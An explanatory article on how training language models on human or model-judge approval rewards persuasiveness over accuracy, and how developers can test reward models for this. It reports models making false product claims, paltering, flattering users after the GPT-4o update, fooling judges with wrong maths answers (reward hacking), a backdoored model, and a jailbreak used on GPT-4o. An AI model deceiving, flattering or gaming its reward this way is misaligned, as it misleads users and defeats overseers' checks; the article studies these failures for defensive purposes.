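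The team measured accuracy with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is high enough to detect an average difference across many thousands of claims, even if the model misjudges individual ones.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and once the researchers controlled for that number, additional false claims made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing inaccuracy as a by-product of packing more information into the conversation.

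This can explain only part of what the reward model did. Selection added about 1.15 claims per conversation, and in the study's comparison of prompts each extra claim went with 0.30 points of persuasion. If the same rate applied, the extra claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35

points out of 2.32. The reward model must have been choosing replies for other qualities too.

The procedure caused a small loss of about two points in accuracy, but it could choose only among replies the chat model would have written anyway. Training the model itself on the same reward could have a much larger effect. Accuracy differed more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently, but it has not published enough detail to show which change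 was responsible.

The reward in this study gave no weight to accuracy, whereas ordinary rankings usually give it some. The study therefore shows the direction in which rewarding persuasiveness changes a model, but provides little evidence of how large the change is when accuracy is also rewarded.

### Claims about features that a customer cannot see

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models before and after RLHF in a simulated shop where the assistant knew more than the customer and the customer's satisfaction was the reward. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The customer asked for a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about the feature.

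The table shows how often Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters said that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant had been given | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. Before training, when the assistant said that a product had the feature, this was true in

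87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) ≈ 73%

of cases. After training it was true in

97.8 ÷ (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9) ≈ 39%

of cases, only slightly better than the 33% a customer would get by picking a product at random. The assistant had become more pleasant to deal with and nearly useless as a source of information about the feature.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature and took the probability it gave each option as a measure of its internal belief. They then calculated a "bullshit index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that the claims match the beliefs exactly or exactly reverse them, and an index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model still represented the facts but its claims depended on them less. This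 evidence is indirect because the method infers belief from a different kind of question.

After RLHF, people gave more than 80% of responses the top satisfaction score, an increase of 48%. Paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, also became 57.8% more frequent. The researchers estimate that each instance harmed the quality of customers' decisions nearly twice as much as before. The confident home-sale answer misleads in much the same way as paltering.

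The changes were smaller outside the shopping scenarios. The four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked increased by about 8% to 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, and by 4% to 10% on political questions. These counts are less reliable than those for product features, because a language model did the labelling and the people who labelled a sample to check it agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

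The trained models came from earlier work by the same group, *RLHS* (2025), which compared immediate feedback with feedback given after the evaluator learns how a decision turned out. The models in the table were trained on immediate feedback. The shop's customer could therefore check nothing before giving a rating, which makes the shop an especially bad case for accuracy.

### Users and paid raters

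A similar problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

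The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

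OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' reaction. A developer who uses approval both to train a model and to test it will tend to miss cases where people approve of bad answers.

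The episode is weaker evidence about paid raters than it may seem. A user who presses a thumbs-up button has asked the question and often wants a particular answer. A paid rater follows written instructions, can be told to put truthfulness first, and has no stake in whether the homeowner owes tax. But the user knows facts that the rater doesn't, such as the distance to the new job. Users also choose when to press the button, so their votes come from an unrepresentative sample of conversations.

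OpenAI's account suggests that the rest of its reward, which it used before the update, was restraining the problem, but OpenAI doesn't say there how much of that reward came from paid raters. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. It also gave no figures on factual accuracy, so the episode is evidence about agreeable answers and only indirectly about wrong ones.

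The distinction also affects how to read the experiments. The general reward model in the reading task learned from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who had written their own prompts, while the task-specific one learned from evaluators recruited to judge such arguments without a time limit. False positive rates rose by about the same amount with both, 23.5 and 24.1 points. Better raters apparently made no difference, but neither reward model was given the passage, so the evaluators' extra care may not have been able to influence the policy. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt how far training on paid annotators' feedback does the same.

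### Newer experiments with model judges

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the human part of Wen and colleagues' experiment with a current model. Several studies from that year trained policies against an LLM judge and compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. These experiments are cheaper and test how the reward affects the policy, but they can't show whether people would accept the same wrong answers.

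The clearest separation between reward and accuracy comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Small Qwen3 models answered school-level maths problems with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and trained on verdicts from a judge that had no reference answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if every correct answer passed, the judge must have accepted at least

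(0.94 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 93%

of the wrong answers after training, up from at least 65% before.

The wrong answers also fooled judges not used in training. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of them. This suggests that the policy had learned something more general than one judge's quirks, which makes it more plausible that the answers would fool people too.

Zhou points out that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the accuracy, since at most 100% of answers can pass. The gap can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy, but only 5 points at 95%. Current models get most school maths right when they can reason, so the gap there can only be small. It can be larger on harder questions, such as those in Tax Agent Bench.

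*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used a control like the one in the reading and programming study. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points on maths problems when it was rewarded for right answers, but made no clear progress when it was rewarded for a judge's approval. The judge accepted one solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Judges and people do not miss the same errors, and a person would probably have caught this one. An even smaller policy made no detectable progress with either reward, so its failure to improve cannot be attributed to the judge.

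Judges that reason before giving a verdict may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on verdicts from small judges and scored the results with a much larger model. Policies earned high rewards from both reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The larger model's scores fell to a very low level for policies trained with non-reasoning judges, but peaked higher and fell less for those trained with reasoning judges. These scores don't measure accuracy, because the larger model is also a judge.

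In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained the most capable policy in this group, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution without a reference answer and voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

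The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. Training at first raised the policy's accuracy from slightly below that level to a peak of 72.6%. A policy trained on the right answers peaked at 77.3%, so training with the weaker judge produced more than half as much improvement. After the peak, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate.

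Training on the same reward first made the policy more accurate and then less accurate, and the change was not visible in the reward curve alone. Kenton and colleagues could locate the peak in accuracy because maths problems have known answers. A developer training on rankings of tax advice would have to find the peak some other way, or stop at an arbitrary point and hope that accuracy had not yet begun to fall.

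## Tests that show whether a reward follows accuracy

Before a developer can test a reward on tax or medical advice, someone must determine which answers are right without relying on the raters whose rankings trained the reward model. This makes several tests possible, most of which need only a few hundred questions.

### Separate scores for agreement and conflict pairs

In the simplest test, experts choose the more accurate answer in each pair, and lay graders, who have no answer key, choose the more convincing one. The developer sorts the pairs into agreement pairs and conflict pairs, then calculates how often the reward model scores the more accurate answer higher in each set.

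A combined figure can completely hide the result. The table shows three hypothetical rewards on a test set where 80% of the pairs are agreement pairs.

| What the reward follows | Agreement pairs | Conflict pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, without mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, with random mistakes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Persuasiveness only | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at the last column could not tell the second reward from the third. But training on the second would tend to make a policy more accurate, while training on the third would only make it more persuasive.

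Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a version of this test, *RM-Bench*, that doesn't need lay graders. For each prompt they prepared a right and a wrong answer, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. In three the styles match, in three the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in three the wrong answer does. A Skywork reward model scored 70.1% overall but 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

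Using style in place of lay judgements saves money, but it assumes that people find the more elaborate answer more convincing. However, the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment usually rejected padding. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which may have removed something useful from right answers or the error from wrong ones.

The test needs enough pairs of each kind. To tell a true score of 60% from one of 75%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

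(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

pairs, or roughly 150. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Telling 60% from 65% would take nearly 1,500 pairs per group. The pairs should also come from different questions, because ten pairs about the same tax exception provide little more information than one.

If one naturally occurring pair in five is a conflict pair, experts have to check about 750 pairs to find 150 of them. At 25 minutes a pair, the rate in Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark, that is more than 300 hours of work. Writing conflict pairs specifically for the test takes less time, but they may be less realistic.

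Counting wins can also make two different rewards look the same. The reward model in the home-sale example gave accuracy some weight but persuasiveness more. It would score 100% on agreement pairs and 0% on conflict pairs, and so would a reward that gave accuracy no weight. The average score differences distinguish them. In the home-sale example, the more accurate answer leads by 1.15 points in agreement pairs but trails by only 0.24 in conflict pairs. For a reward that depended only on persuasiveness, the lead and the deficit would be equal.

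### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can also edit a single correct answer and see how its score changes. One copy has a wrong rate or deadline but is otherwise identical. Another copy keeps every fact and only makes the tone more confident. If the confident tone raises the score by more than the wrong deadline lowers it, the reward model gives more weight to tone than to that fact. The developer should report the average score change from each edit over many questions.

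Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. A correct one-sentence answer, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but only lowered its score to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such results are.

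Whether a drop in score is large depends on how much the score varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a general test of reward models, includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. For a tax question, a developer could write five correct answers in different words and see whether a planted error lowers the score by more than rewording does.

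An edit can change more than intended. If the home-sale answer is changed to divide by 36 months instead of 24 but still gives the limit as 187,500 dollars, the reward model might penalise the bad arithmetic rather than the wrong rule, so the edited copy has to give the limit as 125,000 dollars. Edits to tone can also alter the facts. Replacing "I believe the limit is" with "The limit is" changes only the tone, but deleting "if the new workplace is far enough away" removes a condition the answer depends on.

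Even well-made errors may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to artificial edits for this reason. Making such edits is also wasteful. Liu and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that overcomes a model's training to refuse, to get GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its chat answers. At most 183 of the 519 prompts were left after human annotators checked both answers to each prompt.

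A test containing only false statements would also miss the fault in the confident home-sale answer, which omits an exception. Some edited copies should therefore omit a relevant exception and state the conclusion that would follow without it.

### Many answers from one model

Frick and colleagues used errors that language models made on their own instead of planting them. They took questions from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each of four language models answered questions from all five benchmarks, trying each question 32 times. The researchers dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those it got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This left 2,555 sets of 32 answers.

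They measured how well a reward model separated right answers from wrong ones in three ways:

- **Pairwise accuracy:** how often the right answer scores higher in pairs with one right and one wrong answer to the same question.
- **Area under the curve (AUROC):** the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, after putting the scores for each question on a common scale. A value of 0.5 means that the scores carry no information about accuracy.
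- **Best-of-K curve:** how often the highest-scoring of K answers is right, as K grows from 1 to 32.

The curve is especially useful because it imitates training on a small scale. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, independently on each attempt. Picking an answer at random gives 40% however many there are. A perfect reward would find a right answer whenever the sample contained one, which has the probability

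1 − 0.6^K

or 40% for one answer, 87% for four and 99% for ten. A real reward usually falls somewhere between. If its curve rises and then falls, the larger samples contain wrong answers that the reward overrates, and a policy trained on it may learn to write more of them. Frick and colleagues saw this pattern for many reward models on programming problems.

A reward can also be less accurate than chance. A baseline that scored programs by verbosity ranked the right one higher in only 31% of pairs, which suggests that wrong programs tended to be longer.

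This design produces realistic errors, but a program has to be able to recognise them. In tax, this requirement mostly limits the design to calculations and exam questions, where developers have less need of raters. For free-text advice, experts would have to mark 4,800 answers if the test used 32 answers to each of 150 questions. Eight answers per question would be more practical. Checking only the conclusion also gives full credit to an answer that cites an invented rule but reaches the right figure.

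Answers from a single model may all sound equally confident. The sample can then contain few pairs in which the wrong answer is more persuasive than the right one, and a reward model that does well on it might still prefer a confident wrong answer from another source. Lay graders can judge the same answers to show whether such pairs are rare.

### Blind regrading by experts

Where no program can check the answers, a developer can have experts judge a sample of the pairs that the raters ranked. At least two experts judge each pair independently, without seeing the raters' choice, the reward or the source of either answer. They should choose the more accurate answer rather than the better one overall, because overall preferences are hard to interpret, as the law professors' choices showed. The developer then compares how often the reward agrees with the experts, how often the raters agree with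 the experts, and how often the experts agree with one another.

The rate at which experts agree with one another is the practical upper limit for the reward's score. Matching the experts' choices on 70% of pairs is poor if the experts agree with one another on 95%, but about as good as one can expect if they agree on 70%.

It is not a strict limit, though. Two experts who are each right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on about

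0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 75%

of pairs. A reward that was always right would agree with each of them 85% of the time and so exceed the ceiling. Experts who share a mistake, or a liking for long answers, can also agree with one another and with the reward while all of them are wrong.

Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to spend much of it on difficult pairs. Disagreement among LLM judges can help to find them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three PhD students label texts from 14 political science studies, for example as being about fiscal policy or not. They measured how divided the models were on each text by

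2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of models that chose "yes". The result is 0 if the models are unanimous and 0.5 if they split evenly. The models were much more divided on texts that also divided the students.

To see whether specialists had the same difficulty, the researchers recruited five of them to relabel 20 texts from each of two studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least and 60% of the time on those that divided them most. Crowd workers agreed 60% of the time on the first group and 66% on the second, so their disagreements would have been little help in finding hard cases.

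This is promising, but each study had only ten texts per group, and labelling a speech is a different task from judging legal advice. Judges can also all agree and be wrong, as they often were in Zhou's maths experiment. If every judge misses the partial exclusion for home sales, the pair will look easy. Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the pairs that judges agreed on.

A sample with many disputed pairs also needs reweighting. Suppose that judges dispute 20% of all pairs, and that the reward agrees with experts on 60% of those and 90% of the others. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 75%, while the figure for all pairs is

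0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84%

When experts disagree, unclear instructions may be the cause. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. A developer whose experts disagree about accuracy should first define it more clearly, for instance by deciding whether an answer with a correct conclusion but a missing warning counts as accurate.

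Some pairs will remain unsettled even then. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing a label on them. Suppose experts cannot settle 30 of 200 pairs, and the reward is higher for the more accurate answer in 119 of the other 170. Counting all 30 as errors gives 59.5% accuracy, and counting them all as correct gives 74.5%. If the range is too wide to be useful, the questions need clearer standards before anyone can use them to test a reward.

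### Regression on style and accuracy

An answer may persuade because it is long, sounds certain or has a tidy layout, and a regression can estimate how much each of these matters. The data are pairs of answers with the raters' choices, an expert's accuracy score for each answer, and counts of features such as words, hedges and headings. The regression then estimates the weights in

log-odds of choosing A = a × (difference in accuracy) + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in hedges) + …

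This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score written out as a sum of separate features.

The weights show how much style it takes to make up for a wrong answer. If being right has a weight of 0.9 and every extra 100 words has a weight of 0.3, a wrong answer that is 300 words longer is as likely to win as the right one.

Public leaderboards use a similar method called style control. Chatbot Arena adjusts its rankings for length and formatting, so that a model gains less from writing long answers with many headings. The adjustment does not include accuracy, because nobody has checked the answers. A model's adjusted score still reflects everything else that visitors liked, including a confident tone. To test whether preferences follow accuracy, a developer has to add the experts' scores to the regression.

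The same regression works on the reward model's score differences, and comparing the two sets of weights helps show where a bias came from. If length has a large weight in both, the reward model probably learned the bias from the raters. If the weight is large only for the reward model, the bias more likely came from the training or the underlying language model.

Regression cannot separate features that nearly always occur together. If the accurate answers in a dataset are almost all long, the weights on accuracy and length will be very uncertain. Errors in the experts' scores make this worse because they tend to shrink the weight on accuracy and shift some of it to length. Conflict pairs help because they break the correlation between accuracy and length. An unmeasured feature, such as the presence of invented statistics, can also bias the weights on the measured ones.

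### Tracking approval, accuracy and false positives during training

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still fail once a policy has learned to exploit it. The most direct check is to track the policy's approval, accuracy and false positive rate throughout training. Wen and colleagues used these measures to compare their policies before and after RLHF.

The developer saves copies of the policy at intervals and has each copy answer the same questions. Lay graders judge the answers under a fixed time limit, without knowing which copy wrote them, and nobody sees the same question twice. Approval depends on the other measures in a simple way:

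approval = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (false positive rate)

The table shows an imaginary policy before training and two possible results.

| | Accuracy | Right answers approved | False positive rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| More accurate | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| More persuasive | 60% | 90% | 65% | 80% |

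Approval rises by ten points in both cases. A developer who measured nothing else would count both as equal successes.

The false positive rate can rise even if the policy has not become more persuasive, because training may fix the obvious mistakes and leave those that are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues avoided this by counting only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, but this can leave very few questions. With 250 questions and a policy that is right 90% of the time, at most 25 remain, and the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 20 points either way. Testing an accurate policy therefore requires a larger or harder set of questions.

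Asking graders how confident they are adds useful detail. Wen and colleagues offered five levels from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval. In the reading task, graders accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained. In programming, the increase was mainly at the 75% level, perhaps because graders knew that programs often contain hidden bugs.

The study took 150 hours of human work for only two versions of each policy, so most developers could not repeat it every day. They could instead compare the reward with accuracy on questions with known answers at every checkpoint, and bring in human graders at a few of them, such as when the reward keeps rising while accuracy levels off.

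### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Developers usually summarise a reward model with a single figure, the share of labelled pairs it ranks correctly. This figure is easy to calculate, and a reward model that ranks few pairs correctly is unlikely to be useful. Several studies have tested how well the figure predicts the quality of a policy trained on that reward model.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on copies of the same data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. They then measured how accurately each imperfect version ranked answers and how much of the possible improvement a policy lost by using it.

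The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when the policy was trained on it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh for 0.75, but reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. For a fixed labelling budget, a test set with more answers per question predicted performance better, which supports sampling many answers from one model.

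The experiment may also understate the problem with lay raters. Its reward models differed because of random label changes, but raters who all trust a confident tone make errors that a policy can exploit.

Accuracy predicts so imperfectly partly because it counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward if all the answers it is likely to write get nearly the same score. If the hedged home-sale answer scores 0.501 and the confident one 0.499, the order is right, but the difference gives training very little signal. In the paper's experiments, which again used another reward model as the true standard, a perfectly accurate reward with small differences between scores improved a policy more slowly than rewards that ranked only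 about two thirds of the policy's answers correctly.

Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues note that less accurate rewards tend to stop helping sooner, and that the policy may get worse with longer training. When a reward is used only to pick the best of several answers, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice, however small the differences between its scores.

Accuracy also depends on whose answers the reward model ranks. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 76% of pairs from a public dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. Rewards with this pattern trained policies poorly. But Wen, Lou and colleagues found that testing on answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve predictions of how well the trained policy would perform, so a developer should probably test on both public datasets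 and the policy's own answers.

The subject of the questions matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports training the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a benchmark of cultural questions explained more than 60%. A developer of a tax assistant therefore has little reason to trust a general score.

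A reward model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) compared two ways of scoring reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. The share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. A reward model that chose the hedged home-sale answer because it sounded modest would get credit for a correct verdict, but it would choose wrongly whenever the modest answer was wrong.

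Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama 3.1, each with a different reward model, and compared them using 12,190 votes collected on Chatbot Arena. Among these fairly strong reward models, higher scores on the older RewardBench were correlated with fewer votes for the trained policy. Agreement with earlier human votes was the best predictor of the new votes, better than any measure of correctness. This is unsurprising because both are based on human votes, and it is weak evidence of which policy gave more accurate answers. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, agreement with human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before.

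A reward model's score on its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward is weak. If they are right, the score on conflict pairs deserves more attention than the overall score when choosing a reward model, even when conflict pairs are rare.

The best reward model may also depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop considerably when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the top-scoring reward model on a benchmark is not always the right one to use.

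### Why probing is not enough

If people cannot tell that an answer is wrong, the model's internal state might still reveal it. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to predict, for example, whether the answer is correct. Reliable probes would be much cheaper than expert graders.

Wen and colleagues tried a probe that earlier researchers had used on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt (a backdoor). The original method uses only two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's internal numbers for one text from those for the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new answer lies along it. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the internal numbers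 and trying many settings.

Probing detected the backdoored model's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. But it did little better than guessing on the policy that had learned through RLHF to write convincing wrong programs, even with the best settings.

The difference may arise because a backdoor switches the model between two kinds of behaviour, which leaves a clear internal trace. A policy trained on a flawed reward writes its right and wrong programs in the same way, and may have no internal sign that a program is wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it covered only one family of probes on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Other probes may do better on newer models. To find out, researchers would have to test them on errors from ordinary training, using experts or a program to identify the wrong answers.

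## Ways to make rankings follow accuracy

A developer who finds that a reward follows persuasiveness can either help raters check the answers or ask them to label something else. Experiments support some versions of both approaches, but several sensible ideas did little or nothing to improve accuracy in tests with people.

### Quoted sources

One early remedy was to make the model show its evidence. WebGPT cited web pages, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. A rater could then compare a claim with a few lines of text instead of searching for evidence. If software also confirms that each quotation appears in its source, a policy cannot earn reward by inventing quotations.

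But a genuine quotation can still support a wrong conclusion. The confident home-sale answer could quote the two-year test from the IRS's tax-tips page and still be wrong, because the seller would owe nothing. The GopherCite team similarly warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. A rater can use a quotation to confirm that a rule exists, but has to read text the model did not quote to find out whether an exception applies.

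### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Giving raters time to do their own research might solve this problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 UK freelancers far more time than crowd workers usually get. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

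Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have matched that by accepting all its answers. After about 1,700 hours of research in total, they were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, which was not a significant difference.

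The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants moved less towards the wrong answers than towards the right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But many treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no contradiction is a reason to be more confident, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and research never casts doubt on a right answer. If research exposes 80% of wrong answers, a search that finds nothing should raise confidence to

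0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20) ≈ 94%

If it exposes only 20% of them, confidence should barely rise:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80) ≈ 79%

A lay rater who stops at the tax-tips page has done the weaker kind of search but has no easy way of knowing it.

GPT-4's suggestions for what to check were often unhelpful. Experts reviewed the six suggestions for each of the twelve questions that the model had answered wrongly. On average, they thought 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that misses a rule when it answers can easily miss it again when it suggests what to check. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might write better suggestions, but its remaining errors would probably be harder to find.

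### Arguments for both answers

An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a separate experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions on the same subjects. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. Half first read two arguments written by a model, one for each possible answer. Psychologists had found that people favour their existing beliefs less if they have to consider the opposite.

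The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. Overall, people who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who read the arguments gave somewhat less accurate probabilities than those who didn't. The benefit on the model's wrong answers is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

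A rater who defers less to a model will also reject some of its right answers. If the model is wrong on a quarter of questions, the rater's accuracy on those questions has to rise by more than three times as much as it falls on the rest for overall accuracy to improve. If the model is wrong on one question in twenty, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss.

However, overall accuracy may be the wrong target when training a reward model, because mistakes that raters share don't average out the way random ones do. A method that makes raters' choices slightly more random on all pairs, but makes raters less likely to be persuaded by the wrong answer on conflict pairs, could improve the reward even if their overall accuracy stayed the same.

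In an earlier study that looked more promising, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for factual questions and found that conversations leading to right answers were shorter than those leading to wrong ones, averaging 4.5 turns against 5.6, and that people did best when they had no conversation. People may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the others. The transcripts do not prove this, because hard questions also tend to take longer. But if this explanation is right, the advantage of combining people and models will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their raters know.

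### Debate before a lay judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each model can earn its reward by pointing out what the other left out. In the home-sale example, the model defending the hedged answer could quote the partial exclusion from Publication 523, and its opponent would have to explain why it did not apply. The judge would only have to decide whether a job move qualifies, without first having to discover the exclusion.

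Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result. Debate did better than consultancy in that study and in similar ones.

The comparison favored debate, though, because the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted them would have been right only half the time. A model that answers a real user picks its own answer and is often right. Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with this more realistic arrangement, called open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which debate or any similar method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model.

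More recent work has moved from judging debates to training on them. In a maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, and they propose debate training as a way to reduce that problem. Their judge was a language model, so the result is weak evidence of whether a lay person would choose well between two fluent arguments about tax. A debate also doesn't help if neither model mentions the exception.

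### Feedback after the consequences

In the simulated shop, customers gave their ratings before they could check the product. *RLHS* delayed the rating. After the customer acts on the advice, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees the outcome before giving feedback. A false claim about a product then stops raising the rating, because the simulated customer discovers the missing feature. *RLHS* reports that policies trained this way served people's goals better than policies trained on immediate feedback, and that people were more satisfied with them.

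The method works only if the simulation reveals the mistake. This was easy in the shop because the researchers had decided which products had which features. An accurate simulation of the home sale might show no sign of a mistake, so a rater would have no reason to rank the confident answer lower. The simulation could include an accountant who later tells the owner that the tax was not due, but the model writing that scene would already need information about the partial exclusion.

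Hindsight is therefore more useful when raters can see mistakes without looking for them, such as when a program crashes or the IRS rejects a deduction.

### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

A developer can also change what raters do, for example by asking them to score each answer against a rubric instead of choosing the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 practising lawyers in the United States. It used 30 legal tasks from a collection by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks included drafting counterarguments to a brief and checking a contract for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger.

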